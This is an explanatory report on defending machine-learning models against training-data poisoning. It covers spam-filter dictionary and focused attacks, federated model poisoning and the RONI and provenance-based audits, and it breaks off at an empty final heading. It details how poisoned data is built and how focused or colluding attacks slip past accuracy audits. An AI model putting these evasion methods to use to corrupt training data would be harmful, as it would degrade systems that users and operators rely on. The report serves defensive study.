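# Auditing contributed training data by its effect on model accuracy

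## Why models trained on other people's data need an audit

A machine-learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from examples instead of from rules a programmer writes. Collecting and labelling examples is expensive, so developers often take them from users, outside suppliers or the public web. In some systems, thousands of devices each train a copy of the model and send in the result. Suppliers of data or trained copies have some control over the finished model, and some abuse that control. Poisoning means supplying training data, or a model trained on it, to damage or steer the final model. One defence is the accuracy audit, which accepts or rejects a contribution based on how well a model that includes it performs.

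### A spam filter that learns from its users' mail

An outsider can add material to a training set without breaking into any system. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) studies SpamBayes, a popular email filter. In its scenario, an organisation pools the mail that all its staff receive and retrains the filter on it, say once a week, because spam and ordinary correspondence change over time. Anyone who knows an address at the organisation can therefore write part of the training set. Labelling the messages by hand does not help, because the attacker wants them labelled as spam and a careful employee will correctly label them that way.

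SpamBayes gives each word a score between 0 and 1. Apart from a smoothing step, the score compares two shares:

score = (share of spam containing the word) ÷ (share of spam containing it + share of legitimate mail containing it)

A spam filter trained on 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages might give a spam score of 0.10 to a rare word, such as the name of a small supplier, that occurs in nine legitimate messages and one spam message. If an attacker sends 100 messages containing the word and the filter trains on them as spam, the score rises to 0.92. A common word that occurs in 450 legitimate and 50 spam messages also starts at 0.10, but the same 100 messages raise its score only to 0.25. The filter combines the scores of a message's most telling words into an overall score. By default, it labels a message as spam if that score is above 0.9 and as "unsure" if it is between 0.15 and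 0.9.

Most words in any language are rare, so an attacker who packs a whole vocabulary into each message can ruin many word scores at once. Nelson and colleagues did this with the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet, an old network of discussion groups. About 100 such messages, 1% of a training set of 10,000, made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail, enough that most users would be better off turning it off. The researchers acknowledge that the 1% figure somewhat understates how much text the attacker added, because the messages were very long. When the attacker's messages made up 2% of the total, they contained about 6.4 times as many words as the whole original training set.

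Attackers have also tried this on live systems. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, reports that spammers flagged huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam" to shift Gmail's filter in their favour. They made at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), lists further cases. Users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay within a day of its release in 2016, and somebody fed the malware-scanning service VirusTotal near-copies of one ransomware family until it misclassified that family. All these systems kept learning from new data after release. More recently, poisoning has become a form of protest. Alden (2026), in *Poisoning scraperbots with iocaine*, describes a free program that generates nonsense text to spoil the data that AI companies' bots collect from websites.

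### Three kinds of poisoning

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) sorts poisoning attacks by the errors the attacker wants. An indiscriminate attack aims to increase the model's errors in general, as the messages full of Usenet words did. A targeted attack aims to cause errors only on chosen inputs or classes. For example, a contractor might send a customer spam full of a competitor's company and product names so that the customer's filter blocks the competitor's bid. A backdoor is a targeted attack that causes errors only when a chosen trigger is present. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a traffic-sign classifier that classified stop signs as speed-limit signs when they had a yellow sticker on them.

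A successful indiscriminate attack lowers accuracy across the board, and NIST notes that routine monitoring of a model's performance will usually reveal it. A targeted attack can affect only its target, so measuring accuracy may not reveal it. When Nelson and colleagues added 300 attack messages to an inbox of 5,000, the attack changed how the filter classified a targeted future email in 60% of trials, even though the attacker had guessed only 30% of that email's words.

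### Raw data and model updates

In the spam example, contributors send raw data to a central trainer, who can read each message, delete it and retrain. Federated learning is designed so that the trainer can't do this. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) proposed it for data that people would rather not upload, such as their photos or everything they type on a phone. The contributors, usually called clients, keep their data, train locally and send only model updates to a server, which combines them. One round of the basic method, federated averaging, works as follows.

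1. The server picks a random group of clients and sends each of them the current model, which amounts to a long list of numbers called parameters.
2. Each client in the group trains that model on its own data, in one or more passes, and this changes the parameters.
3. Each client sends its changed parameters back to the server.
4. The server averages the returned models parameter by parameter, giving each client a weight proportional to its number of training examples. The average becomes the current model for the next round.

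Averaging two models does not always produce a usable one. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten digits. The average of two networks performed badly if they had started from different random parameters, but better than either network if they had started from the same ones. This is why every client receives the same model in step 1.

The scheme's weakness is that one client can distort the result. Suppose three clients hold 100, 300 and 600 messages and return the values 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5 for one parameter. The new value is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.44. If the smallest client returns 50 instead of 0.2, the new value is 5.42, and that client could have produced any other result by choosing a different number. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) makes the general point that a single faulty machine can skew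 a plain average arbitrarily.

A malicious client also has more freedom than the author of a spam message. It can poison its local data and then train as instructed (data poisoning), or it can write the update directly (model poisoning), a distinction made in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026). *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of model poisoning in which the attacker works out what the honest updates will add up to, then scales its own parameters so that the average produces the model it wants. In both cases, the server receives only the updates and has no training data to inspect.

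Those numbers vary among honest clients as well. A phone holds one person's data, and McMahan and colleagues define federated learning partly by the fact that no single client's data represent the whole population. Papers call such data non-IID, for "not independent and identically distributed"; this report calls it uneven data. If each department of the organisation trained the spam filter on its own mail, the word "invoice" would be a sign of legitimate mail in the accounts department's model, but a sign of spam in the model of a department that receives invoices only from fraudsters. Each model might do badly on the other department's mail even without an attack. An audit has to cope with this, because an honest contributor with unusual data may score as poorly as an attacker.

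### The parts of an accuracy audit

Many defences against poisoning look for statistical outliers among the contributions, or replace the average of each parameter with the median so that one extreme value has little influence. An accuracy audit instead judges a contribution by its effect on the model's accuracy. Even very unusual data or parameters pass if a model that includes them performs well enough on labelled examples.

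Accuracy audits vary widely in cost and assumptions, but all have four parts, and most of the differences come from how the designer specifies those parts.

Audits differ first in the unit they judge. The unit may be a single example, as in Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), the method Nelson and colleagues proposed for their spam filter. It may also be a batch of examples or everything one contributor supplied, including a locally trained model. Judging small units lets the trainer remove bad material precisely, but it requires more tests, and one example among thousands may change accuracy too little to measure. Larger units need fewer tests, but rejecting one can discard good material along with the bad. Bursztein recommends a check on the largest possible unit, the whole retrained model. The operator keeps a "golden dataset" of known attacks and normal content, and deploys a new classifier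 only if it handles that dataset correctly. This helps protect users from a badly trained classifier, but it doesn't identify whose material was at fault.

Audits also differ in which model they score. A central trainer can train a model for the audit with the suspect material included. A federated server can test the model that a client returns, as in the methods that *GuardFed* (2025) groups as evaluation-based. It can also measure how a single client's update changes the shared model, as *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018) does in adapting RONI to federated learning. Neither of the server's options is clearly better. A client's own model may be weak just because the client has few examples, and a single client's effect on the shared model may vanish when the server averages updates from hundreds of clients.

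The third part is the audit set, the labelled examples used to score the models. Papers also call it the quiz set, the validation set or the auditing data. Accuracy on the audit set is used to estimate accuracy in real use, so the examples need correct labels and should resemble the inputs that the finished model will receive. The set also needs to be large enough, because with 50 examples one extra mistake lowers measured accuracy by two percentage points. The spam filter's operator can set some messages aside, provided that the attacker did not write those too. This is harder for a federated server, because federated learning is meant to keep users' data off the server. *FedFG* (2026) objects that methods of this kind often need an extra dataset that strict privacy rules would exclude. Some designers instead have the server generate audit examples with a generative adversarial network (GAN),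 a system that learns to produce realistic data.

The last part of the audit is the cut-off, the score below which it rejects a contribution. The cut-off can be a fixed level of accuracy or a permitted drop in accuracy. The federated version of RONI in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* rejects any contribution that scores below zero. A stricter cut-off catches more attackers but also turns away more honest contributors, so any report of an audit's success needs to give both the true detection rate, which is the share of malicious contributions rejected, and the false rejection rate, which is the share of honest ones rejected.

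In the first test of RONI, Nelson and colleagues used 105 attack emails, 15 for each of seven variants of the attack with long word lists, and 120 ordinary spam messages. The ordinary spam counts as honest here because nobody wrote it to damage the filter.

| | Rejected | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack emails | 105 | 0 | 105 |
| Honest emails | 0 | 120 | 120 |

The true detection rate is 105 ÷ 105, or 100%, and the false rejection rate is 0 ÷ 120, or 0%. With only 120 trials, however, the true false rejection rate could still be as high as about 2.5%, using the usual 95% confidence bound. If the organisation trains on 10,000 messages a week and 100 of them are attacks, a 2.5% rate would reject nearly 250 honest messages, more than twice the number of attack messages.

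## Retraining with and without a suspect example (RONI)

The most direct way to measure a training example's effect on a model is to train the model with and without it and compare the results. Reject On Negative Impact (RONI) applies this test to each suspect message before it enters a spam filter's training set. If the filter makes substantially more mistakes on an audit set when trained with the message than without it, the operator leaves the message out.

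Nelson and colleagues introduced RONI in 2008 with a small preliminary test. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) fully specified it in *The security of machine learning* and tested it on more mail. Nelson (2010) reports largely the same RONI results in a doctoral thesis, *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, and credits a preliminary version to a 2008 master's thesis by Udam Saini. NIST expands the acronym differently, as "Region of Non-Interest", and describes RONI as excluding any example that lowers accuracy. Both original versions allow some loss of accuracy, because an honest message can also lower measured accuracy.

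### The first version (2008)

For each suspect message, Nelson and colleagues drew 20 training messages and 50 audit messages at random from the mail already in the filter's training pool, half of it spam. They trained SpamBayes on the 20 messages, trained it again on the 20 plus the suspect, and compared the two filters' mistakes on the audit messages. They did this five times with fresh samples and averaged the change.

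A small training set makes the effect of one message easier to see. The suspect makes up nearly 5% of a set of 21 messages, but only 0.01% of a set of 10,000. But ordinary messages also have larger effects in a small set. The most disruptive of the 120 ordinary spam messages reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter labelled correctly by an average of 4.4, out of about 25 in each audit set. The least disruptive of the 105 attack emails reduced it by an average of 6.8.

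Any cut-off between 4.4 and 6.8 would have separated the two groups, which explains RONI's perfect score in that test. But Nelson and colleagues found this gap using messages they already knew to be attacks or ordinary spam. An operator doesn't know which messages are attacks and needs a rule for setting the cut-off in advance.

### The 2010 algorithm

Under the rule that Barreno and colleagues added, the operator sets aside some trusted messages, called the calibration set, and measures how much each one changes the filter's accuracy. The operator rejects a suspect message only if its effect would be extreme among the effects of the trusted messages.

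The operator starts with a body of trusted, correctly labelled mail and a pool of candidate messages. The procedure is as follows.

1. Pick a calibration set at random from the trusted mail and set it aside.
2. From the rest of the trusted mail, draw several pairs, each made up of a training set and an audit set. The two sets in a pair have no message in common, but different pairs may overlap.
3. For each pair, train a "before" classifier on the training set. Count the audit messages it correctly labels as spam (true positives) and those it correctly labels as legitimate (true negatives).
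4. Add the candidate to the training set, train an "after" classifier and count again on the same audit set.
5. Subtract the "before" counts from the "after" counts and average the differences over all the pairs. This gives one average change in true positives and one in true negatives.
6. Put every calibration message through steps 4 and 5 as if it were a candidate. Find the median and the standard deviation of the resulting changes, separately for true positives and true negatives.
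7. Reject the candidate if either of its average changes falls below the corresponding cut-off.

With *k* pairs, the average change in true negatives for a candidate is

change = (1/*k*) × the sum over all pairs of (true negatives after − true negatives before)

and its cut-off is

cut-off = median of the calibration changes − 3 × their standard deviation

The formulas for true positives are the same. Once the operator has tested all the candidates, the real filter trains on those that passed.

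The audit counts results for spam and legitimate mail separately because an attack can improve one count while ruining the other. For example, a filter that labels everything as spam catches all the spam but loses all the legitimate mail. If the audit used overall accuracy, the extra spam caught would partly offset the legitimate mail lost, and a harmful message would look less harmful than it is.

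### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. An operator uses three pairs, and each audit set contains 50 legitimate messages and 50 spam messages. The candidate is a long spam message full of ordinary business words.

Among the calibration messages, the changes in correctly labelled legitimate mail have a median of −0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.8. The cut-off is therefore −0.2 − 3 × 0.8 = −2.6. For spam, the median is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 1.0, so the cut-off is −2.9.

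| Correctly labelled | Pair 1, before → after | Pair 2, before → after | Pair 3, before → after | Average change | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate mail | 47 → 41 | 46 → 41 | 48 → 41 | −6.0 | −2.6 |
| Spam | 39 → 40 | 40 → 41 | 41 → 41 | +0.7 | −2.9 |

Training on the candidate slightly improves spam detection, but the filter correctly classifies six fewer legitimate messages on average. This change of −6 is well below the cut-off, so the operator rejects the candidate.

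The example also shows why the calibration mail has to be trustworthy. Suppose one of the 50 calibration messages is an attack message with an effect of −6. It barely moves the median but increases the standard deviation enough to lower the cut-off from −2.6 to about −3.6. The audit would still reject the candidate. With six such messages, the cut-off would fall below −6 and the candidate would pass. An attacker who had already poisoned enough of the trusted mail could get later attack messages through the audit.

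### The dictionary attack and the focused attack

The attacks that Barreno and colleagues used to test RONI are based on how SpamBayes combines word scores. Raising the score of one word never lowers the overall spam score of a message that contains it. An attacker who wants to block a future legitimate message should therefore put every word the message might contain into the attack emails. The number of words needed depends on what the attacker knows about the message.

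An attacker who knows only the victim's language can include its whole vocabulary. The researchers call this the dictionary attack, and they tried it with three word lists:

- the 98,568 words in the dictionary of Aspell, a free spelling checker
- the same 90,000 Usenet words as in the 2008 attack
- an idealised list of every possible word, which no attacker could send but which shows the worst case

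The Usenet list did more damage than the longer Aspell list because it included the slang and misspellings that people use in real mail.

Nelson reproduces several emails, dated from 2006 to 2010, that consist almost entirely of unrelated words and may have been attempts at such attacks. Too few arrived to poison a large commercial filter.

The focused attack targets one expected email by sending spam that contains guessed words from it. A contractor might use it to block a competitor's bid. The attack messages can be of normal length, which makes them harder to spot. In Nelson's tests on an inbox of 10,000 messages, about 100 attack messages containing half of the target's words caused the filter to label the target as spam or unsure more than 90% of the time.

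### Results on honest mail and dictionary attacks

For the 2010 experiment, Barreno and colleagues used about 1,000 trusted messages, half of them spam. They set aside 25 legitimate and 25 spam messages for calibration. From the other 950 they drew three pairs of sets, each with 100 training and 100 audit messages. They ran five trials on each of 20 splits of the mail. The results are not directly comparable with those of 2008 because the sets are larger and the cut-off came from the calibration rule.

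The first candidates were 1,000 honest messages. RONI wrongly rejected 2.8% of the legitimate mail and 3.1% of the spam, or about 30 messages in all. If the changes followed a bell curve, only about 0.13% of honest messages would fall past the cut-off of three standard deviations below the median on one count, and at most 0.27% on either of the two. Honest messages with effects this harmful were actually about ten times as common.

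RONI then rejected every dictionary-attack message from all three lists. Each message's effect was more than five standard deviations from the median, and the cut-off was three. The table gives the share of mail that the filter labelled correctly. In the rows with an attack, attack messages made up 1% of the training mail.

| Training mail | Legitimate mail, without RONI | Legitimate mail, with RONI | Spam, without RONI | Spam, with RONI |
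|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 97% | 95% | 80% | 87% |
| Aspell attack | 66% | 95% | 98% | 87% |
| Usenet attack | 47% | 95% | 99% | 87% |
| Every possible word | 4.6% | 95% | 100% | 87% |

Under attack, the unprotected filter caught almost all spam only because it labeled so much mail as spam. With RONI, the results are the same in every row because the audit removed all the attack messages.

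The first row shows RONI's effect when there is no attack. With RONI, the filter correctly labelled slightly less legitimate mail but more spam, despite having fewer training examples. Barreno and colleagues suggest that some non-attack messages do more harm than good to the filter's accuracy, perhaps because they happen to resemble attack messages. On an equal mix of spam and legitimate mail, overall accuracy rose from 88.5% to 91%. However, the share of legitimate mail labelled "unsure" rose from 2.5% to 4.6%, and the share labelled as spam rose from zero to 0.3%. Users might still prefer the filter without RONI, because losing a legitimate message is usually worse for them than getting spam in the inbox.

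A simpler defence against dictionary attacks would be to refuse to train on very long messages. A limit of 5,000 words or other tokens would exclude fewer than 1% of the legitimate messages in the researchers' mail collection. Nelson points out that the collection lacks many of the original attachments, so real mail may be longer. An attacker could also split the dictionary across several shorter messages.

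Splitting the dictionary across several messages might weaken RONI too. A message with a twentieth of the vocabulary would raise the scores of far fewer words, so its effect on the audit set would probably be smaller. The RONI experiments used whole dictionaries, and their perfect detection rate may not hold for split ones.

### Why the focused attack escapes

RONI did much worse against the focused attack. It rejected only 7% of the attack messages when the attacker had guessed 10% of the target's words, and 25% when the attacker had guessed all of them. The 7% rate is little more than twice RONI's 3.1% rejection rate for honest spam.

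The next table gives the share of target emails that the filter correctly labelled as legitimate, averaged over 35 attacks. Attack messages again made up 1% of the training mail.

| Share of the target's words guessed | Without RONI | With RONI |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 79% |
| 30% | 30% | 36% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 19% |
| 90% | 0% | 20% |
| 100% | 0% | 21% |

RONI rescued about a fifth of the targets that a well-informed attacker would otherwise have blocked. The attack still succeeded against the other four-fifths.

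Barreno and colleagues attribute the difference to what the audit set contains. A dictionary message changes the scores of words that occur in all kinds of mail, so it is bound to affect some of the 100 audit messages. A focused message changes the scores of the words in one future email, which is not in the audit set and may have little in common with the messages that are. A bid for a building contract could contain the competitor's name, the names of its staff and a project number, none of which appears in anyone else's mail. The filter can learn to treat these as signs of spam without making any more mistakes on the audit set.

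A focused attack can slightly lower the spam scores of other legitimate mail. A word's score depends on the share of spam that contains it. Each attack message adds to the total spam, which lowers that share for every word the message leaves out. The score then falls for any of those words that also occur in legitimate mail. Nelson observed these small decreases in the experiments. A legitimate audit message with none of the attacked words would therefore be slightly less likely to be classified as spam.

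This also helps explain why RONI caught more attack messages when the attacker guessed more of the target's words. An attack message that copies more of the target also contains more of the words the target shares with other mail, so it affects the audit set more. But an attacker can avoid much of that overlap by choosing distinctive words and leaving out common ones, which are also harder to poison.

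An operator who knew the target could simply put it in the audit set. *Target-aware RONI*, a variant in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018), does something similar after an attack has succeeded and the operator has noticed the resulting mistake. It works backwards from the misclassified input to the training examples that may have caused it:

1. Draw several small subsets of the training data, keeping only those on which a classifier labels the target correctly.
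2. Add the suspect example to each subset and retrain.
3. Reject the example if the share of retrained classifiers that mislabel the target exceeds a cut-off.
4. After testing all the examples, repeat the process with a lower cut-off, so that the most harmful examples go first.

The researchers tested this variant against their own targeted attack, which limits the harm that each poisoned example does by itself. The variant reversed 15% of the attacks on a detector of Android malware, 20% on a system that predicts data breaches, and 40% on a system that predicts which software flaws attackers will exploit. It also reduced that last system's overall performance to about two-thirds of the original level. Ordinary RONI detected none of the attacks when it finished running. Knowing the target therefore helps, but it does not solve the problem when several examples cause the damage together.

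### The cost of retraining for each example

RONI takes a lot of computation because it needs several new classifiers for every candidate. With three pairs and 1,000 candidates, the operator has to train 3,000 "after" classifiers on 101 messages each. That means processing about 303,000 messages, compared with 1,000 for training the filter once. The operator also has to classify 300 audit messages for every candidate. Barreno and colleagues report that RONI increased their training time roughly a hundredfold. They had not optimised their code or run it in parallel, and they left open whether the defence would be worth the extra computation in practice.

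For SpamBayes, much of this work is avoidable. The filter learns by counting words, and Nelson notes that it learns the same model whether it trains on all messages at once or one at a time in any order. An operator could therefore train each "before" classifier once, add the candidate's words to its counts, run the audit, and then subtract those words. Most of the remaining computation would be classifying the audit messages.

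RONI may also slow the filter's learning. Barreno and colleagues describe a user who correctly labels a new type of spam that differs from earlier spam and resembles some legitimate mail. For example, if criminals begin to imitate delivery notices, training on the first fake notice raises the spam scores of words that occur in real ones. The audit set comes from older mail, so it contains real notices but no fakes. The audit therefore measures the harm to legitimate mail but not the benefit of catching the new spam, and it may reject the example that would most improve the filter. Barreno and colleagues did not measure this effect and say it may or may not matter in practice. It is most likely to matter for filters that retrain often because spam keeps changing.

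RONI takes far more computation with neural networks, because there is usually no quick way to add or remove one example. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* also considered RONI for a network that classifies small photographs, but the researchers did not run the audit because it would have required training more than 50,000 classifiers for each cut-off. On the malware and data-breach tasks, which used simpler kinds of model, RONI often did not finish in the time allowed. According to NIST, later methods for cleaning training data need less computation than early approaches such as RONI.

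Randomness in training also makes the test harder to apply to neural networks. SpamBayes always produces the same filter from the same mail, so any difference between training with and without the candidate comes from the candidate. But two neural networks trained on the same data usually differ, because training starts from random parameters and takes the examples in random order. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) measured how removing single examples changed a small network's output. The output varied so much between retrainings that the effects of removing different examples were almost indistinguishable until the researchers averaged over a very large number of retrainings.

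A RONI audit of such a network would have the same problem. Random variation would increase the standard deviation of the calibration changes and lower the cut-off, so more harmful examples would pass. Averaging over many training runs would reduce the variation but multiply the computation required. In *LoRIF* (2026), a study of methods for tracing a model's behaviour to its training data, measuring the effects of 50 examples took 2,550 training runs. For each of 50 random seeds, the researchers trained one model on all the data and 50 models with one example missing from each.

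Retraining once per example is infeasible for large language models, as Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, point out. A common alternative is the influence function, which estimates the effect of removing an example without retraining. For a training example *z* and a test example *q*, it is

influence = ∇L(*q*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(*z*)

Here L is the loss, a measure of the model's error on an example, and ∇L is its gradient, which describes how the loss changes as each parameter changes. H describes the curvature of the average training loss, and its inverse is used to estimate how removing *z* would shift the parameters. A positive result predicts that the model would do worse on *q* without *z*, and a negative result predicts that it would do better. RONI tries to reject examples whose removal would improve the model.

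The formula assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which rarely happens with neural networks. Sindlinger and colleagues note that removing one example at a time tends to miss effects that a group of examples produces together. RONI has this weakness, and so would an exact version of the formula's calculation. If the training set already contains 100 near-identical attack messages, removing one leaves 99 to do the same damage. Retraining without the whole group would reveal the damage and take far fewer training runs than testing each message separately.

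## Judging everything one contributor supplied

A group of messages can do damage that no single one reveals. Suppose a simple spam filter labels messages containing the word "invoice" by a majority vote of the training messages that contain it. Honest users have supplied 60 such messages, all legitimate. One account then supplies 100 spam messages with the word. The audit set has 200 messages, 20 of which are legitimate and contain "invoice".

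| Training data | Votes for spam | Votes for legitimate | Accuracy on the audit set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest messages only | 0 | 60 | 95% |
| Honest messages and one attack message | 1 | 60 | 95% |
| Honest messages and 99 attack messages | 99 | 60 | 85% |
| Honest messages and all 100 attack messages | 100 | 60 | 85% |

The attack lowers the filter's accuracy by ten percentage points, but adding one attack message to the honest data doesn't change accuracy, and neither does removing one from the full set. RONI's small training samples would not help much, because even if a sample held only six of the honest messages, one attack message would lose the vote six to one. Removing everything the account supplied restores accuracy to 95%.

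### Grouping examples by origin

The trainer can remove an attacker's examples together only by knowing which examples came from the same source. Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues (2017) group examples using provenance data in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*. Provenance data records where each example came from and what happened to it on the way. A record might give the device that took a measurement, its software version, the user account or the place.

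The method assumes that an attacker can't forge the records of where the data came from and controls only some of the sources. Credit card fraud detection fits both assumptions well. A criminal can misreport transactions to mislead the detector, but can't change which account a transaction belongs to and probably controls only a few accounts.

The version for partly trusted data needs an audit set of examples that the trainer has checked or obtained from a closely controlled source.

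1. Choose one feature of the records, such as the device, that is likely to separate poisoned examples from honest ones.
2. Put all untrusted examples with the same value of that feature into one group.
3. Train one model on all the untrusted data and another on the same data without one of the groups.
4. Measure the accuracy of both models on the trusted examples.
5. If the model trained without the group is more accurate, reject the group and delete it from the training data.
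6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for the next group, using whatever data remain.

With ten devices that supply 100 examples each, this takes about ten retrainings, compared with at least 1,000 for RONI.

The feature used to group the data matters a great deal. If an attacker has exploited a flaw in one software version, grouping by version puts all the poisoned data in one group, while grouping by city scatters it among clean examples.

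### Tests with compromised devices

Baracaldo and colleagues simulated devices that supply training data for a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with a boundary. They compared their method with the 2010 version of RONI, giving both a trusted set of the same size. They then tested the final models on 5,000 separate clean examples.

The first attack used artificial data with two features and two classes. The attacker took honest examples, flipped their labels and moved their features towards the other class. Two of the twelve devices were malicious and supplied 200 poisoned examples. Without a defence, the attack lowered accuracy by about 20% on average. The group audit needed at least 120 trusted examples to do better than no defence, and with 280 the resulting model came close to one trained only on honest data. RONI did poorly even with larger trusted sets.

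The second attack, which Biggio and colleagues designed in 2012, adjusts each poisoned example step by step to increase the classifier's errors. In this test, the classifier had to tell handwritten fours from zeros, and the attacker supplied 20 poisoned examples. The group audit helped a lot with 90 trusted examples, while RONI needed at least 120 to do better than no defence.

The researchers also varied the share of malicious devices in the first attack. The table gives the final model's accuracy when each device supplied 50 examples. Random guessing would score 50%.

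| Malicious devices | No defence | RONI | Group audit | All poison removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.8% | 89.0% | 83.4% | 93.1% |
| 20% | 62.1% | 65.9% | 72.8% | 93.0% |
| 30% | 50.2% | 50.6% | 73.0% | 92.6% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 83.3% | 92.5% |
| 70% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 56.3% | 91.4% |

The group audit did far better than RONI against heavy attacks, but with 10% malicious devices it left the model worse than no defence did, probably because this version makes no allowance for chance. It rejects a group if removing that group raises accuracy by any amount, so an honest device can lose all its data because the model happened to get one or two more audit examples right without it.

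Baracaldo and colleagues conclude that the method's advantage over RONI shrinks as each device supplies more examples. Their results support this only when 10% or 20% of the devices are malicious. Averaged over all seven shares of malicious devices they tested, the advantage was about 13 percentage points with 10 examples per device, 16 with 50 and 15 with 70.

The set-up also favoured the group audit. Malicious devices sent only poisoned data, honest devices sent none, and the trainer grouped the data by the right feature. An attacker who mixed a little poison into mostly good data would be harder to catch, because removing the group would also remove useful examples.

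Baracaldo and colleagues also discuss a rival method, Probability of Sufficiency, which Chakarov and colleagues proposed in 2016 for debugging machine-learning tasks. Like RONI, it judges each example by its effect on a model's performance on trusted data, so it should have the same trouble with effects that many examples produce together. But Baracaldo and colleagues did not run it, so their results don't show how it would have compared.

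### Adding a cut-off

The same group, Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, added a cut-off in a later paper, *Detecting Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning in IoT Environments*. The paper considers a regulator that places sensors around factories to learn how emissions affect air quality. A factory's managers could release a harmful chemical next to the sensor on days when they expect the city's air to be good, so that the model fails to connect the chemical with pollution. The managers can corrupt what their own sensor measures, but each sensor signs its readings cryptographically, so they can't pass the readings off as another factory's.

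To set the cut-off, the trainer replaces a random group of untrusted data with a trusted batch of the same size, then trains the model with and without that batch. The change in accuracy shows the effect of removing an honest group. The researchers repeated this 20 times and rejected a group if removing it raised accuracy by more than the mean of these changes plus one standard deviation. If the changes follow a bell curve, about one honest group in six would exceed this cut-off. RONI's cut-off of three standard deviations is much more lenient. The researchers note that users can adjust the cut-off.

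With 300 trusted examples, this version still improved the model when seven out of ten devices were malicious. In the 2017 test, which also used 100 examples per device, the group audit stopped helping once half the devices were malicious.

If there are hundreds of groups, even a whole group may have too small an effect to measure. The later paper's solution is to draw 10 to 20 groups at random, train on them with and without the suspect group, and average the result over several draws. This resembles RONI's test of single messages, except that the random groups may also contain poison.

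### Working without any trusted data

Checking examples by hand can be too expensive or too slow, so Baracaldo and colleagues also give a version for wholly untrusted data. It uses the contributors' own examples as the audit set.

1. Group the examples by origin, as before.
2. Split each group at random, with half going into the training set and half into the audit set.
3. For each group, train one model on the whole training set and another without that group's half.
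4. Score both models on the audit set, leaving out the examples that came from the group under test.
5. If the model trained without the group is more accurate, delete the group from both sets.

Step 4 prevents a malicious source's data from counting in its own favour. The researchers show why this is needed using points on a line. The 200 honest points are mostly labelled 0 to the left of zero and 1 to the right, so the correct boundary is at 0. A malicious source adds 10 points at position 10 and 20 points at position 1, all labelled 0. Training on everything moves the boundary to 2.84, and training without the malicious source moves it back to −0.20.

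But if the source's points stay in the audit set, the corrected model looks worse. It correctly labels the points at position 1 as 1, but the attacker has labelled them 0, so the audit counts its answers as mistakes. Measured accuracy falls from 82% to 78% and the source passes. If the source's points are left out, accuracy rises from 82% to 93% and the audit rejects the source. A trainer without provenance records couldn't leave them out, because nothing would link a source's training examples to its audit examples.

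In the later paper, Baracaldo and colleagues tested this version on the handwritten fours and zeros. It improved the model when fewer than 25% of the devices were malicious. At 25% it did no better than having no defence, although they write elsewhere in the paper that it helped at that level. Either way, it tolerates much less poisoned data than the version with trusted data, which is unsurprising when the attacker supplies part of the test data.

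### When contributors collude

Leaving a source's examples out of the audit set doesn't remove those of its accomplices. Baracaldo and colleagues demonstrate the problem with two malicious devices, A and B. Device A adds 40 points at position 5 and B adds 40 at position 2.5, again all labelled 0, which moves the boundary to 4.54. When the trainer audits A, only A's points are removed from the audit set. Training without A moves the boundary back towards zero, past B's points, which now count as mistakes. Measured accuracy falls from 89% to 78%, so A looks like a valuable contributor.

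B can also make an honest device look harmful by placing points just beyond the shifted boundary. Removing the honest device's data moves the boundary further out, so B's points count as correct and measured accuracy rises.

In the researchers' simulation, the audit still caught B when it tested B. The researchers therefore suggest rechecking the other devices after each rejection. With 100 devices, this could raise the number of comparisons from 100 to about 10,000, although testing the devices with the most suspicious data first should reduce that number.

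A trusted audit set prevents these tricks, but colluders can still protect each other by supplying more poison than they need. Suppose that in the "invoice" example, two accounts supply 70 spam messages each instead of one account supplying 100. The vote is now 140 to 60. Removing either account leaves it at 70 to 60, so the filter makes the same mistakes and both accounts pass. Since neither is rejected, nothing triggers a recheck. Removing both would fix the filter, but the trainer doesn't know which two to remove. With 100 contributors, there are 4,950 pairs to try and 161,700 groups of three.

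Rose, Lycklama and colleagues (2024), in *UTrace*, prove a more general version of this. Let L_c(θ) be the loss of a model with parameters θ on clean data, and L_p(θ) its loss on poisoned data. Training on a mixture with a share α of clean data looks for the parameters that minimise

α × L_c(θ) + (1 − α) × L_p(θ)

Suppose at least one model achieves the lowest possible loss on both kinds of data. That model also minimises the weighted sum of the two losses, and any model with a higher loss on either kind has a higher sum. The best models are therefore the same for every α strictly between 0 and 1. If several contributors supply the same poisoned data, removing one of them changes α but not the set of best models.

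Backdoors come close to meeting the theorem's condition. The trigger doesn't occur in clean data, so a large enough network can learn the clean task and the attacker's task without conflict. However, the proof assumes perfect training and identical poisoned datasets, and real attacks will satisfy these assumptions only roughly.

An audit can avoid the problem by starting from data that contain no accomplices. Baracaldo and colleagues suggest, as future work, training a model on trusted data alone and adding one contributor at a time. In the "invoice" example, either account's messages would then outweigh the 60 honest ones on their own, and the audit would catch that account. This method needs enough trusted data to train a reasonable model, which is more than an audit set requires.

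### Averaging over random subsets

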